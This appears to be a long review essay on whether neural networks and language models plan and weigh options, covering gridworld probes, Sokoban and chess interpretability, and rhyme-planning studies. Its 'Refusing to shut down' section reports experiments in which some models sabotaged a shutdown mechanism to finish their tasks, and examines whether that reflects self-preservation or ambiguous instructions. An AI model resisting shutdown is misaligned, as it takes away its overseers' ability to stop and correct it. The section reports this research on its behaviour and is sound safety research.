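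A better sign of inference is a correct response to a stimulus the model hasn't yet tried since the rules changed. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) describes a task that tests for this in people and language models. The player learns which response goes with each of several stimuli, and then all the correct responses reverse. A player who has memorised the pairs separately has to get each one wrong before relearning it, while one who has grasped the pattern can make one mistake and then reverse all the others. Still, a system might also do this by storing two complete sets of responses and switching between them, like a thermostat with "heat" and "cool" settings.

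A model that predicts how people adapt may not adapt well itself. Centaur is a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, including a task in which the rewards reversed. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports 32 runs in which Centaur played a similar game by itself. On average, it shifted only weakly away from the slot machine that had stopped paying, and in some runs it chose that machine every time. The paper also shows that a model that relies on repetition can predict people's choices in this game reasonably well, because people often repeat their choices.

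### Devaluing an outcome

Outcome devaluation would be a stronger test than most of these, because it gives the model no feedback to learn from. Schulz and Scheuber designed such a test for language-model agents, though they did not run it:

1. Train an agent to give particular responses to particular cues, with different outcomes as rewards. Train one copy briefly and an identical copy for much longer.
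2. Make one outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent.
3. Present the cues again without feedback, and see whether the agent still works for the worthless outcome.
4. Ask it which response earns which outcome.

If only the long-trained copy keeps responding, and it still represents what each response earns, it has probably formed a habit. If both copies keep responding and neither represents what its responses earn, the agent more likely never learned the connection. An experimenter who can find the part of the network that links cues directly to responses can check for a habit by silencing that part. An agent with a habit should then start to respond according to the outcome's new value.

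An experimenter can skip the training by describing the whole history to a model and asking what it does next. Schulz and Scheuber note that GPT-3 showed signs of planning in a choice task presented as text, so language models may well pass this version of the test. But a passage about a reward that has become worthless already suggests how a sensible person would behave. They therefore recommend comparing the trained agent with a *told copy*, which reads the training history but doesn't go through the training. If the two behave alike, the result could have come from the description alone.

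*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a related experiment on whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. For each task, a model received two prompts that differed only in what would follow if the work succeeded, such as lives saved in one country or another. Judges who didn't know the stakes compared the two pieces. The models did not reliably do better work for the outcomes they preferred.

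For a rat, that would be a failure to act on an outcome's value, but for a language model it is harder to interpret. The model may already be writing as well as it can, or may not treat the promised lives as real. A preference could also affect which task it picks without affecting how well it does the task. A test closer to the devaluation test would let the model choose between two tasks, then change what each would achieve.

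### A key that opens nothing

Arghal and colleagues ran several behavioural tests on GPT-OSS-20B and also examined its internals. They gave the model a whole grid as text and asked it to move to a goal square, one step at a time. It made the best available move 97% of the time on the smallest grids (7 by 7 squares) and 79% of the time on the largest (15 by 15). It did so every time on open grids and two thirds of the time in dense mazes.

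Rotating or reflecting the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to the model's performance. So it hadn't just learned to favour one direction, as the agent in CoinRun had. But a fixed rule for finding routes would also pass these tests, because all of the changes were visible in the input and the four moves always did what their names suggest.

The experiments with keys varied whether the key was useful. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, it took the key in 17% of runs, so its behaviour depended mostly on whether the key was useful. Although 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key, only about 3% of its moves were wasted.

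Another version had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, compared with about 50% expected if it had no preference for the key or for one side of the grid. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% without it, a gap small enough to be chance. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, it resembles the pigeon that kept pecking at a light because food usually followed the light.

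They then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. A small neural network identified up to 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a simpler linear probe on the same grids. The neural network nearly always marked the goal's square as the goal, but it often marked neighbouring squares as the goal too, and it was poor at identifying walls. Its best estimates of the model's and goal's positions were off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids.

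Of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% would have been right on the map that the probe recovered. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many errors came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. I would give that figure less weight, because two of the four moves on an open grid often bring the model closer to the goal, so some bad moves will look right on an inaccurate map by chance. The model's moves also fit the real grid better than the recovered map, at about 87% against 82.5%, which suggests that the model was using information the probe had missed.

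Another decoder predicted the next ten moves at once from the model's activations. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the model wrote out any reasoning, and 66.5% using activations from afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Using the activations from before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a low baseline here because a route across a grid often repeats the same move several times in a row. But a larger decoder did no better overall, so the decoder probably wasn't computing the routes itself.

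The reasoning seems to have shifted the model's activations towards its next step. The next move became easier to read from them, but the accuracy of the recovered map fell from 75% to 60%, and sequences of five or more moves became harder to read.

None of this shows that the model uses its internal map to choose its moves. To test that, Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they did this in every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Changing a single layer had no effect at the places where the map had been decoded with probes. The model may keep several copies of the information, or the probes may have picked up a copy that it doesn't use.

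### Refusing to shut down

Changing an action's consequences can also help identify a system's goal. Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested a simpler explanation, that the models had two conflicting instructions and it was unclear which took priority.

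In their version, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to request problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. Partway through, it received information that its next request would shut down the machine. They ran each version 1,000 times and counted the model as complying only if it made the request immediately.

| What the model was told | Complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
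| A shutdown message may come, and it must allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

In the other 93% of runs, the model often tried to submit its answers early or save its work instead of sabotaging the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 runs each.

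The last row is the most useful for identifying the models' goal, because it works like the test that separates the mouse's ends from its means. Once the answers are in, staying on no longer helps to finish the task. If staying on were a goal in itself, the models would still have had a reason to resist, but none did. Their earlier resistance therefore looks like a means of finishing the maths. If anything, this makes the models look more like choosers, since they resisted only when it was useful.

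A commenter on the post objected that clear instructions might outweigh the model's reasons for staying on without removing them. On this view, the model understands that a shutdown would stop it from finishing the task, and could draw the same conclusion about many other tasks. One reply distinguished this task-specific reasoning from a general tendency to stay on that training might have produced. Task-specific reasoning is enough to explain the results, but they can't rule out a weak general tendency. Gemini's output also often raised the possibility that the shutdown was part of the puzzle, so it may not have believed that anything was at stake.

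The wording of the instruction affects shutdown resistance so much that an experimenter who tried only one wording could have reported almost any level of resistance. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Palisade's paper on more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, reports that resistance varied with the clarity of the instruction and even with where it appeared. Palisade's clearer instructions reduced resistance without ending it, and the Google DeepMind researchers found that those instructions worked less well than their own in their version of the test.

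### An apparently free choice

People who write an essay against their own opinion often move towards the view they defended, and they move further if they believe they chose to write it. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o for the same pattern. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one on an unrelated subject, and then rated him. In some conditions the researchers ordered it to write a particular essay. In others they told it that it could freely choose whether to write for or against Putin, but that an essay on one of those sides would be more useful to them.

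After writing an essay, GPT-4o shifted its ratings towards the essay's position, and shifted them further when it had been given a "free choice". Compared with an unrelated essay, a favourable one raised the ratings by 2.0 standard deviations when the researchers had ordered it and 2.7 when they had offered a choice. An unfavourable essay lowered them by 1.4 and 1.8 standard deviations respectively. Better writing doesn't seem to explain the larger shifts under choice, because the difference remained after the researchers controlled for essay quality, as rated by another model.

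Lehr and colleagues accept that part of the shift may be carry-over from the essay, since a language model tends to continue in the tone of the text before it. They argue that carry-over shouldn't depend on choice, and see the extra shift as a sign of something that works like a human self. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, reply that the offer of a choice is also part of the text, and that small changes in wording often have large effects on these models. When they repeated the first experiment, the ratings shifted even when the user had supplied the essay.

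That is good evidence that the basic shift doesn't depend on the model having written anything. But Cummins and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison between choice and orders, so their experiment doesn't explain the extra shift. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), the original team, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, say that new data invalidate the criticism and stress that they never claimed the model was sentient.

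Imitation could also explain the extra shift. In ordinary writing, someone who volunteers to praise a politician probably likes him more than someone whose boss demanded it. A model that continues text plausibly should therefore give warmer ratings after volunteered praise, even if it has no self. Psychologists have also published this result for decades, so the model could be imitating their reports.

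In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) repeated a famous conformity experiment in which several people give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the participant replies. GPT-OSS-120B never conformed when the prompt described an ordinary group task. When the prompt named the experiment, it conformed 83.3% of the time, sometimes after stating the right answer. The rate fell to 39.2% when invented symbols replaced the lines. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed, whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

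The same approach would suit the essay experiment, with an invented leader and a less familiar set-up. Schulz and Scheuber also suggest asking models from other developers to predict how a person would respond to the same text. They tried this on a study in which GPT-4 scored as more anxious after reading about traumatic events, and three such models predicted both the direction and the size of the change. When other models can predict a result from the text alone, the result can't show whether the tested model has an internal state or is continuing the story.

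Even a result that survived these checks would be weak evidence about whether GPT-4o chooses. The experiment measured GPT-4o's opinions after it had been offered a choice, and the researchers had already hinted at which essay they wanted. To test the choice itself, they would have to let GPT-4o write either essay and vary the consequences of each. For example, they could tell it that a newspaper will print the favourable essay and nobody will read the other, then swap these outcomes and see whether it writes a different essay.

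## Plans inside game-playing networks

A network that compares routes can behave exactly like one that has learned a good rule for each situation, so researchers have looked for the comparison in networks' activations. Games suit this work because a researcher can calculate the correct plan in advance and know what to look for. The researcher can also easily build a level with two routes to the goal, change the activations, and see whether the network takes the other route.

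### A network that pushes boxes

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull, so one push into a corner can make the level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error. The network is model-free, meaning it has no component built to predict what a move would do. It has three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square of the grid. Before each move, it runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a *tick*.

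Networks of this design solve more levels if they get extra ticks before their first move. That suggests planning, but a complicated set of rules of thumb might also benefit from more time. Bush and colleagues therefore set three requirements for planning:

- the network forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions;
- it evaluates them by predicting their consequences;
- the plans influence what it does.

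To look for plans, they trained probes to predict two things from the 32 numbers at a square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Because "never" is correct for most squares, a probe that always output "never" would look accurate. The researchers therefore used a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a probe identifies most of the squares with a given answer and rarely gives that answer wrongly.

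Averaged over the five possible answers, the second layer's probe scored 0.93 for boxes and 0.86 for the player. Similar probes given only the contents of the square scored 0.25 and 0.23. That baseline is easy to beat, because it is hard to predict where a box will go from the contents of one square. When the probes could also use the eight surrounding squares, they scored 0.95 for boxes using the activations and 0.52 using the grid itself.

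The decoded answers usually form connected paths from boxes to targets when laid out on the grid. To see how these paths develop, Bush and colleagues made the network stand still for the first five moves of each of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra ticks per game. Over those ticks, the decoded plans became better predictions of what the network later did.

The network also needed more time when it had to look further ahead. The researchers built levels in which pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target blocks a corridor with another box at its far end. The network solved at least half of these levels with no extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but it had to stand still for three moves first when the corridor was 14 squares long.

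### Steering the network onto the longer route

To test whether the plans influence behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the player, and another 200 with a short and a long way to push a box. The network normally took the short route. A probe contains a list of 32 numbers for each possible answer, and adding one of these lists to a square's activations should make the network represent that answer there. The researchers added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a trial as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random lists of similar size.

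| Layer changed | Player takes long path | With random lists | Box takes long way | With random lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random lists worked surprisingly often, probably because disrupting one of two routes leaves only the other. Their results also varied widely. In the third layer, the average for the player's path was 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points over five sets, so at least one set must have succeeded in well over half of the levels. The most convincing comparison is for boxes in the third layer, where the random lists hardly ever worked.

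Another experiment is harder to explain as disruption, because it made the network play better. The network solved none of 200 levels with a blockable corridor unless it had extra time. When the researchers added the information that the player would step into the corridor, the network often solved the levels without extra time. Adding this information worked well in the second layer, even though the researchers had not directly changed the network's plan for the box at the entrance. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects a conflict between the two plans and moves the box out of the way.

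Evaluation is the requirement with the weakest support. The main evidence comes from examples in handmade levels, where the decoded plan first takes a box down an impossible route and then changes to a longer one that works. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route mid-game, the plan changed to go around it in all five examples they show, but when they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in only three of five. The network may stop searching once it has a complete route, as a person might.

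Evaluation matters because an ordinary thermostat, which has no alternatives to evaluate, could pass a simple version of the other two tests. The position of its metal coil predicts whether the heater will soon come on, and pushing the coil by hand changes what the heater does.

### How two routes compete

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found out much more about how such plans arise by analysing the inner workings of another network of the same design. The 32 numbers per square in each of its three layers form 32 maps of the grid, or *channels*, so the network has 96 channels in all. Many have a simple meaning. For example, a high value on a square in a "box right" channel means the network will push a box right from there.

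The researchers identified 59 channels that store paths. Erasing the information these channels carried over from the previous move cut the number of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing this information from a random 37 of the path channels still cut the number solved by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

The network builds a path one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. If the path runs into a wall, a negative value appears there and spreads back along the path, erasing its last few steps so that another route can form. When the researchers made the negative values at one wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. In cases of apparent backtracking from 512 levels, the same change prevented the erasure 85.1% of the time in the channels for distant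 moves and 48.9% of the time in the channels for imminent moves.

This provides a mechanism for the evaluation in Bush and colleagues' examples. The network drops a route because of where it leads, which is a basic form of evaluation by consequences.

Taufeeque and colleagues also built a level with two equally good routes from a box to a target. At first, both routes appeared in the channels with similar strength. Channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, so the slightly stronger route soon eliminated the other. When the researchers cut the connections that caused this suppression, both routes stayed active. So the network had represented the route it didn't take, and competition between the two had determined which one it took.

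It is less clear that the network compares how good the routes are. Training had penalised every step, so a shorter route was worth more, but the strength of a path in the channels doesn't reflect its length. The researchers showed this with a 13-square route and a 7-square route to the same target. When they started the network with each route two squares short of completion, it took the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter route two squares short, it took the shorter one. Normally the network favours short routes because they tend to connect first.

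This experiment resembles the option-value test, since changing how close each option was to completion changed the network's choice. But the researchers tested only one level, and they changed progress in planning rather than the value of the result. The network compares routes well enough to prefer one that works over one that doesn't, but its preference for the better of two working routes is largely a by-product of which one it finishes planning first.

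Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. That description fits if the goal is just to connect boxes to targets. They found the same main components in four other networks they trained separately. They can't yet explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes its plan needlessly.

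### Looking ahead in chess

Researchers had found signs of look-ahead in a chess network before either of these studies. Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The complete program compares moves because its designers built the search to do so. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and asked whether the network looks ahead by itself. The network receives one position and gives a probability for each legal move.

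"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved but a weaker network didn't. In one of them, White gives up a knight, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate. A player who doesn't foresee the rook move has little reason to give up the knight.

The researchers replaced the activations at one square with those from a slightly altered position. They chose alterations that strongly affected Leela's choice but not the weaker network's. In a middle layer, doing this at the square where the third move would land (the rook's square in the example) reduced the probability of the correct first move by an average equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. For each puzzle, they also found the largest effect among the squares not involved in the first move, the third move or the alteration. These effects averaged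 the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 37%.

They also found a connection that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this one number to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar ones, had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. A probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

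These results are good evidence that Leela's network uses information about the move it will make after its next one. They don't show how often it does so in ordinary positions, because Jenner and colleagues picked puzzles where look-ahead was likely. They also looked at only one line of play per puzzle, so they didn't test whether the network compares several.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether the network compares different lines of play, using 609 puzzles in which it gave about equal probability to two lines. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. The network's choice between the two first moves therefore depended partly on what would follow each of them, as we would expect if it compares the lines. Cruz also found traces of the fifth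 move and faint traces of the seventh.

### Are rejected moves valued?

A network can find a winning move and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would have played if its processing had stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some earlier layer, but the final layers replaced it with a worse one. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found were present in these puzzles too.

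The correct move involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and the network often played a quieter move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a general preference for safe play was overriding the look-ahead. They changed the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. In a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same change but failed 129 that it had solved before, so the preference for safety is sometimes useful.

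Leela's network also has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from the position it receives as input. Comparing two moves with this output requires making each move on the board and running the network on the resulting position. In 97.0% of the puzzles where the network had dropped the correct move, this output rated the position after that move above the position after the move it chose. The network can therefore rate the correct move's outcome higher when given the resulting positions, but it may not have calculated either estimate while choosing.

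There is good evidence that these networks represent moves they don't make, but only partial evidence that they assign values to those moves. The partial evidence is that the routes in Sokoban compete by strength and the lines in Cruz's puzzles affect each other's chances. Neuroscientists have seen brain activity in monkeys alternate between the values of two pictures during a choice, but none of the chess studies has found a separate value for each move inside the network during the choice, or run the option-value test.

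### The limits of probes and interventions

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses. Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier probes for Sokoban had relied partly on channels that merely tended to be active at the same time as the path channels. When they tried to change the network's next action by altering its plan for the player, they succeeded 53.2% of the time using the path channels and 20.7% using a probe. When they altered its plan for the boxes, the success rates were much closer, at 86.3% using the path channels and 82.5% using a probe.

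Cruz could decode the opponent's reply from the activations of Leela's network, but disrupting the square of that reply had no significant direct effect on the first move. As with GPT-OSS-20B's map of its grid, it is unclear whether the network does not use the information or stores other copies of it.

Interventions can also fail because they are too strong. When Bush and colleagues varied the strength of their interventions, weak ones had little effect, and very strong ones succeeded less often than moderate ones. Changing more squares on the long route helped when the intervention was weak but hurt when it was strong. This is probably because a large change pushes the activations outside the range the network normally produces, where its behaviour may reveal little about how it usually works.

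Random lists of the same size are a useful but incomplete check, because a random change may produce less typical activations than an equally large change in a direction in which the activations often vary. Jenner and colleagues reduced this problem by taking replacement activations from another chess position, so each replacement was one the network actually produces. The resulting mixture of two positions might still never occur in normal play.

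As in the option-value test, a successful intervention may only have triggered a response. Adding "right" to a box's square might make the network push the box right without changing its plan. Bush and colleagues have some evidence against this. In their examples, the plan decoded after the intervention followed the rest of the long route, including squares they hadn't altered. Measuring this across all 400 levels would be more convincing.

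Cruz concedes that his experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching, and suggests testing the network on chess with slightly different rules. This would be a version of the changed-consequence test, which none of these experiments includes. Adding a wall in Sokoban changes the situation but not what a push does. The connections that extend a path in Taufeeque and colleagues' network encode where each push sends a box, and they stay fixed after training. If a push to the right started sending boxes up, the network would probably keep planning by the old rule, unless its memory of recent moves could correct the plan.

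## Plans inside language models

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, but a probe can often predict a word from the model's activations well before the model writes it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) explains why this doesn't show that the model is planning. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, even though the model only has to add two to the last number.

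They found something similar in real models. They gave several models the opening sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. In Llama-3 8B (8 billion parameters), a probe could predict fairly well which of four common animals was coming before the model had written anything. The researchers then replaced the activations at the end of the prompt with those from a story that had led to a different animal. If those activations had held a plan, the other story's animal should have appeared. It appeared less than 10% of the time in every model, and usually the animal didn't change at all. The words before the animal weren't specific to it either. In a phrase like "a small, curious fox", many other animals would have fitted just as well as the fox.

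### A rhyme before the line

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported much better evidence of planning in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They broke its activations down into *features*, patterns that each respond to one recognisable thing. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

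When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended its line with "habit" much more often. The earlier words in the line changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The researchers could also make the line end with a word that didn't fit, such as "green", by injecting a feature for that word. This worked 70% of the time in a sample of 25 poems.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, object that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one model that outsiders can't inspect. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, notes that Lindsey's team found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems. Their method may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

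### Two conditions, and an accountant

Hanna and Ameisen turned the rhyme result into a definition. They call planning that a model doesn't write down *latent planning*, and they require an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

- *forward planning*: the representation causes the model to write that word or concept, at some point after the very next token;
- *backward planning*: it also causes the model to write words beforehand that prepare for it.

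The second condition excludes many cases. A model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so the representation did not affect the words before "Austin".

To test both conditions, the researchers used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", so the model has to write "an" before the word that requires it. They gave five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 called for "an" and the rest for "a".

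All five models did well when the answer was "a", the more common article in English. The two smallest wrote "a" every time. Accuracy on "an" cases rose with model size, and only the 14B model got more than 80% of them right. The smaller models could find the right answer and still get the word before it wrong. In a similar task about counting animals, they wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb.

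Hanna and Ameisen then looked for features that were active just before the article and stood for the coming noun. They tested these planning features in three ways:

- **Removal.** They took sentences that a model had completed correctly and set its planning features to zero. The model became less likely to write "an" where it was needed, but "a" was hardly affected.
- **Amplification.** They took sentences that a model had got wrong and raised the planning features to five times their usual strength. This greatly improved the "an" cases, even in the 4B and 8B models. Amplifying random features didn't help.
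- **Blocking indirect effects.** An "accountant" feature might raise the probability of "an" directly, simply because the two words often occur together. The researchers therefore repeated the changes while holding all the other features at their original values. The effects became much weaker, and amplification now did harm as often as good.

The last result suggests that much of the influence passes through an intermediate step, in which the planned noun activates features that promote the right article. The model could still be treating "an accountant" as one long word, in which case it wouldn't need a plan. Hanna and Ameisen answer that the same mechanism appears in "there is 1 dog left", where the verb and the number are much less likely to form a single unit.

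This is good evidence of planning, but only one word ahead, and couplets require planning further ahead. The researchers collected 985 first lines on 43 topics and had each Qwen-3 model write the second line. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time. At the end of the first line, they then suppressed the features for the expected rhyme and boosted those for another sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so they meet the first condition at least sometimes.

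The models mostly fail the second test, which checks whether a line written while the model is pushed towards a new rhyme prepares for that rhyme. If it does, the new rhyme should complete that line more easily than it completes the original line. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both versions and had the model supply another, while still pushing it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often for both. The models usually began the second line of the couplet with little planning and retrieved the sound from the first line only near the end.

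A few features were exceptions, such as a "night" feature that was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers boosted such features in ordinary stories, the 14B model wrote a coherent passage leading up to the word about 10% of the time. They suggest that training puts little pressure on models to prepare further ahead. During most of training, a model predicts each word of an existing text, so the text supplies the right "an" even when the model would have written "a".

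### Why the rhyme studies disagree

Maar and colleagues report both forward and backward planning in all 23 of the open models they tested, including some with only a billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over lines that rhyme with "pain", did the same for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added the difference between the averages to the activations at a single token near the end of the first line. In nearly all the models, the second line then ended with the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed.

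To test whether the earlier words of the second line set up the rhyme, the researchers deleted the first line and the second line's final word, then asked the model for a new final word. It came from the right rhyme family more often than chance would predict, although the model no longer had the word it was supposed to rhyme with. Lines written under the intervention did about as well on this test as ordinary ones.

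These results conflict less with Hanna and Ameisen's than they seem to. Maar and colleagues tested whether a line makes its rhyme more likely than chance, while Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the altered line makes the new rhyme more likely than the original line does. Slight preparation in the last few words could pass the first test and fail the second. Hanna and Ameisen's method also missed many rhyme features, so their intervention was probably less complete.

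The place of the intervention also matters, because changing the activations at the word "pain" may change only the model's record of how the first line ended. A model that looked up that record only at the last moment would still write a different rhyme. An effect from changing the activations at the line break is harder to explain this way, because the model must already have carried the information forward from the rhyme word.

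In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the last word and the line break in 14 models from three families. In the largest model of each family, probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break. They then replaced the activations in every layer at one of these positions with those from a couplet with a different rhyme.

| Model | New rhyme after changing the last word | New rhyme after changing the line break |
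|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

All three models had the information at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on it. About halfway through that model's layers, the influence over the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break. Five *attention heads*, components that copy information from one token to another, account for most of this shift. Each percentage comes from only five pairs of couplets, so the figures are rough. But Maar and colleagues also found that intervening at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test.

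Jacopin looked for the Claude result in four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. When Jacopin injected a rhyme word at the line break, it became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme did not change. Replacing all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with another rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when Jacopin left them unchanged.

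Jacopin doesn't think this refutes the original finding, since Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably hundreds of times larger than these models. Planning also increased with size in most of these studies, so weak results in small models are little evidence of what the largest current models do.

### Holding one word or weighing several

Even if a model does settle on "rabbit" and write towards it, it is a chooser only if it also compares "rabbit" with another ending. Meeting Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions doesn't show that it does, since a thermostat's dial setting meets rough equivalents of both. Turning the dial changes both the room's final temperature and the heating along the way.

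The Claude experiment provides some evidence that the model had alternatives. "Rabbit" and "habit" were active together, and suppressing one led the model to produce the other. But the experiment didn't show that the model ranked the two words by how good a line each would make. The model may have produced "rabbit" just because "carrot" had already made it more active.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) looked for alternatives more directly in *Internal Planning in Language Models*. They trained small language models to find a path between two points in a network. Each problem had two correct paths and a decoy, with no intermediate points in common. They asked whether a model that went on to write one correct path also carried information about the other, a property they call *branch awareness*.

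They compressed the activations from before the answer into a short code, A, and each path into a code, B. They then calculated the *mutual information* between the two:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ].

This measure of information is zero if knowing one code tells us nothing about the other. When paths were four points long, including the start and the goal, the activations carried 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy. With six points, the ratio fell to 1.45. A second group of models, trained to predict several tokens at once, had ratios of 6.3 and 1.8.

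How far ahead the models planned depended on the task. On the short paths, the activations before the answer contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, as if the models had worked backwards from the goal. In models trained on an artificial grammar, where nearby tokens matter most, there was only about a fifth as much information about the model's state ten tokens later as about its state at the next token.

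These results are correlations, since the researchers didn't intervene on the activations. A model has to work out which points connect to the goal before it can find any path, so information about the second path may be a by-product of that step. To test whether the model could have chosen the second path, they could have erased the first from the activations and seen whether the model wrote the second, much as Bush and colleagues did with routes in Sokoban. The task also couldn't show whether the model compared the paths' values, because both paths were equally correct.

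*From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) describes a probe that reads from a model's activations which of several possible next tokens has the best long-term prospects. At points where the model was uncertain, the researchers made it write the token that the probe scored highest. The share of correct final answers rose with the number of these interventions, reaching 54.5% with 64. The activations therefore contain information about the relative value of several options. But the probe made the comparison, and its choices would have improved the results little if the model had already been choosing by those values.

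### Does written reasoning supply the comparison?

Many models now write out their reasoning before they act, often listing options and what each would lead to. If the decision depends on that text, the comparison between options may happen there, even when researchers can't find it in the activations. Researchers can test for this dependence by editing the text and seeing whether the decision changes.

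Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, followed GPT-OSS-20B as it reasoned about moves on a key-and-door grid like those of Arghal and colleagues. They interrupted the reasoning at many points, made the model pick a direction immediately, and recorded the probability of each direction. Over 1,276 decisions, the average probability of the move the model finally made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The most likely move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning.

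By the time the model announced a decision in its text, its preference had almost always settled, typically 523 tokens earlier. The remaining text may have served to check the decision or just to justify it. But the reasoning did influence the model's choices. When the researchers gave it part of its reasoning from a different decision, the move it picked followed the borrowed text. The changes they tried to its activations had much less effect.

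The evidence that the model picked the move with the best result is weaker. Okcu and colleagues used the model's moves to estimate the value it assigned to each position. When the model reasoned before moving, those estimates predicted only 45% of its moves in new positions, while guessing among four directions would get 25%. In three cases the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked.

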